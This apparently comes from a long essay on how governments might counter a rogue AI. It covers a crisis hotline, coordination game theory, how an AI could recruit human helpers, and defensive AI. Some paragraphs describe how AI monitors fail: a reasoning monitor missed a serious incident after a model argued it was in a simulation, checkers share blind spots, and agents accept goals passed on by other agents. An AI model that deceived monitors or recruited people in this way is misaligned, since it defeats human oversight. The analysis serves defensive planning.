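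The White House did not define an "incident" under the US-China agreement, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

A hotline would save time, but it could not make either side believe the other. If China said that a rogue AI had attacked American power stations, American officials would know that China might say the same if it had carried out the attack itself. To be convincing, China might have to share records that revealed how its networks worked. Both sides would also need to be sure that the AI was not forging the messages.

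Governments might hesitate even if they agreed about the danger. Suppose each country gains 10 units of benefit if a rogue AI is stopped, but loses 4 by shutting down its own national networks, and the shutdown works only if every country needed takes part. If two countries are needed, each should join when it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to do so. If ten are needed and each is 90 per cent likely to join, the chance that the other nine all join is only 39 per cent, so each country would do slightly better to stay out.

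Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because everyone would gain from acting together but nobody wants to act alone. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so they could achieve a lot without waiting for everyone else. But each might fear that the other would exploit it while its networks were down. The RAND players worried that hostile states would use the crisis to attack, and wanted ways to deter those states.

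### People who might help the AI

An AI would not need to win over most people. Around 1900, about 1,000 senior officials, nearly all of them British, governed some 300 million people in India. They could do this because Indians filled most of the lower posts and made up most of the army. Many took the work for its pay and security.

An AI could offer pay and security too, and it could hire people online without revealing what they were working for. Others might help it knowingly, because they believed that an AI would govern better than politicians or that it would be wrong to switch one off. A government losing a war might also accept an AI's help, as the Tlaxcalans accepted the Spaniards'. Public warnings might put off people who had not realised whom they were helping, but would do little to dissuade a government that saw the AI as its best hope of survival.

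People who opposed the AI might also disagree about how to fight it. In two of the RAND runs, the players discussed what to ask of the public but did not reach agreement. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

### Other AI systems as allies

Outside support greatly improved insurgents' chances in past wars, but if an AI threatened every country, people would have no foreign power to turn to. The only likely outside help would come from other AI systems.

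The main reason to think defensive AI could offset a rogue AI's advantage is that people would start with far more computing power. Vermeer points out that the rogue AI might have to get its computing power from hijacked machines, whereas people could give a defensive AI whole data centres. If an AI's abilities depend on how much computing power it has, the defenders might have the more capable system.

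AI can also search far more material than people can. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 770 years to review the flagged records at ten minutes each. Anthropic also tested new monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and found that they reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents.

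But a defensive AI might be fooled. Another type of monitor, which looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, missed the most serious of Anthropic's incidents. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and so was doing no real harm, and the monitor accepted this. OpenAI found that its agents did not always distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. Hostile agents might therefore be able to recruit the systems people send to stop them.

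Using several monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss one in ten attacks would together miss one in a hundred if their errors were unrelated, but could still miss one in ten if the same trick fooled both. Anthropic used Claude to check Claude's records, so the checker might have shared some weaknesses with the models it was checking. A rival company's model might share fewer of them, but companies train their models in similar ways.

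The other emergency measures could also hinder a defensive AI. Shutting down the internet might cut it off from the computers it was supposed to clean, and an electromagnetic pulse might damage its data centres.

Defensive AI looks most useful against rogue agents, because people would have many more AI systems than the agents did and could check much of those systems' work. If the opponent were an AI workforce, most of the capable systems might already be on its side. Against a self-sufficient superintelligence, an ally strong enough to help would probably have to be a superintelligence too. People might have no way to make that ally give up power afterwards, as the Poles could not free themselves from Soviet control after the Soviet army drove out the Germans.
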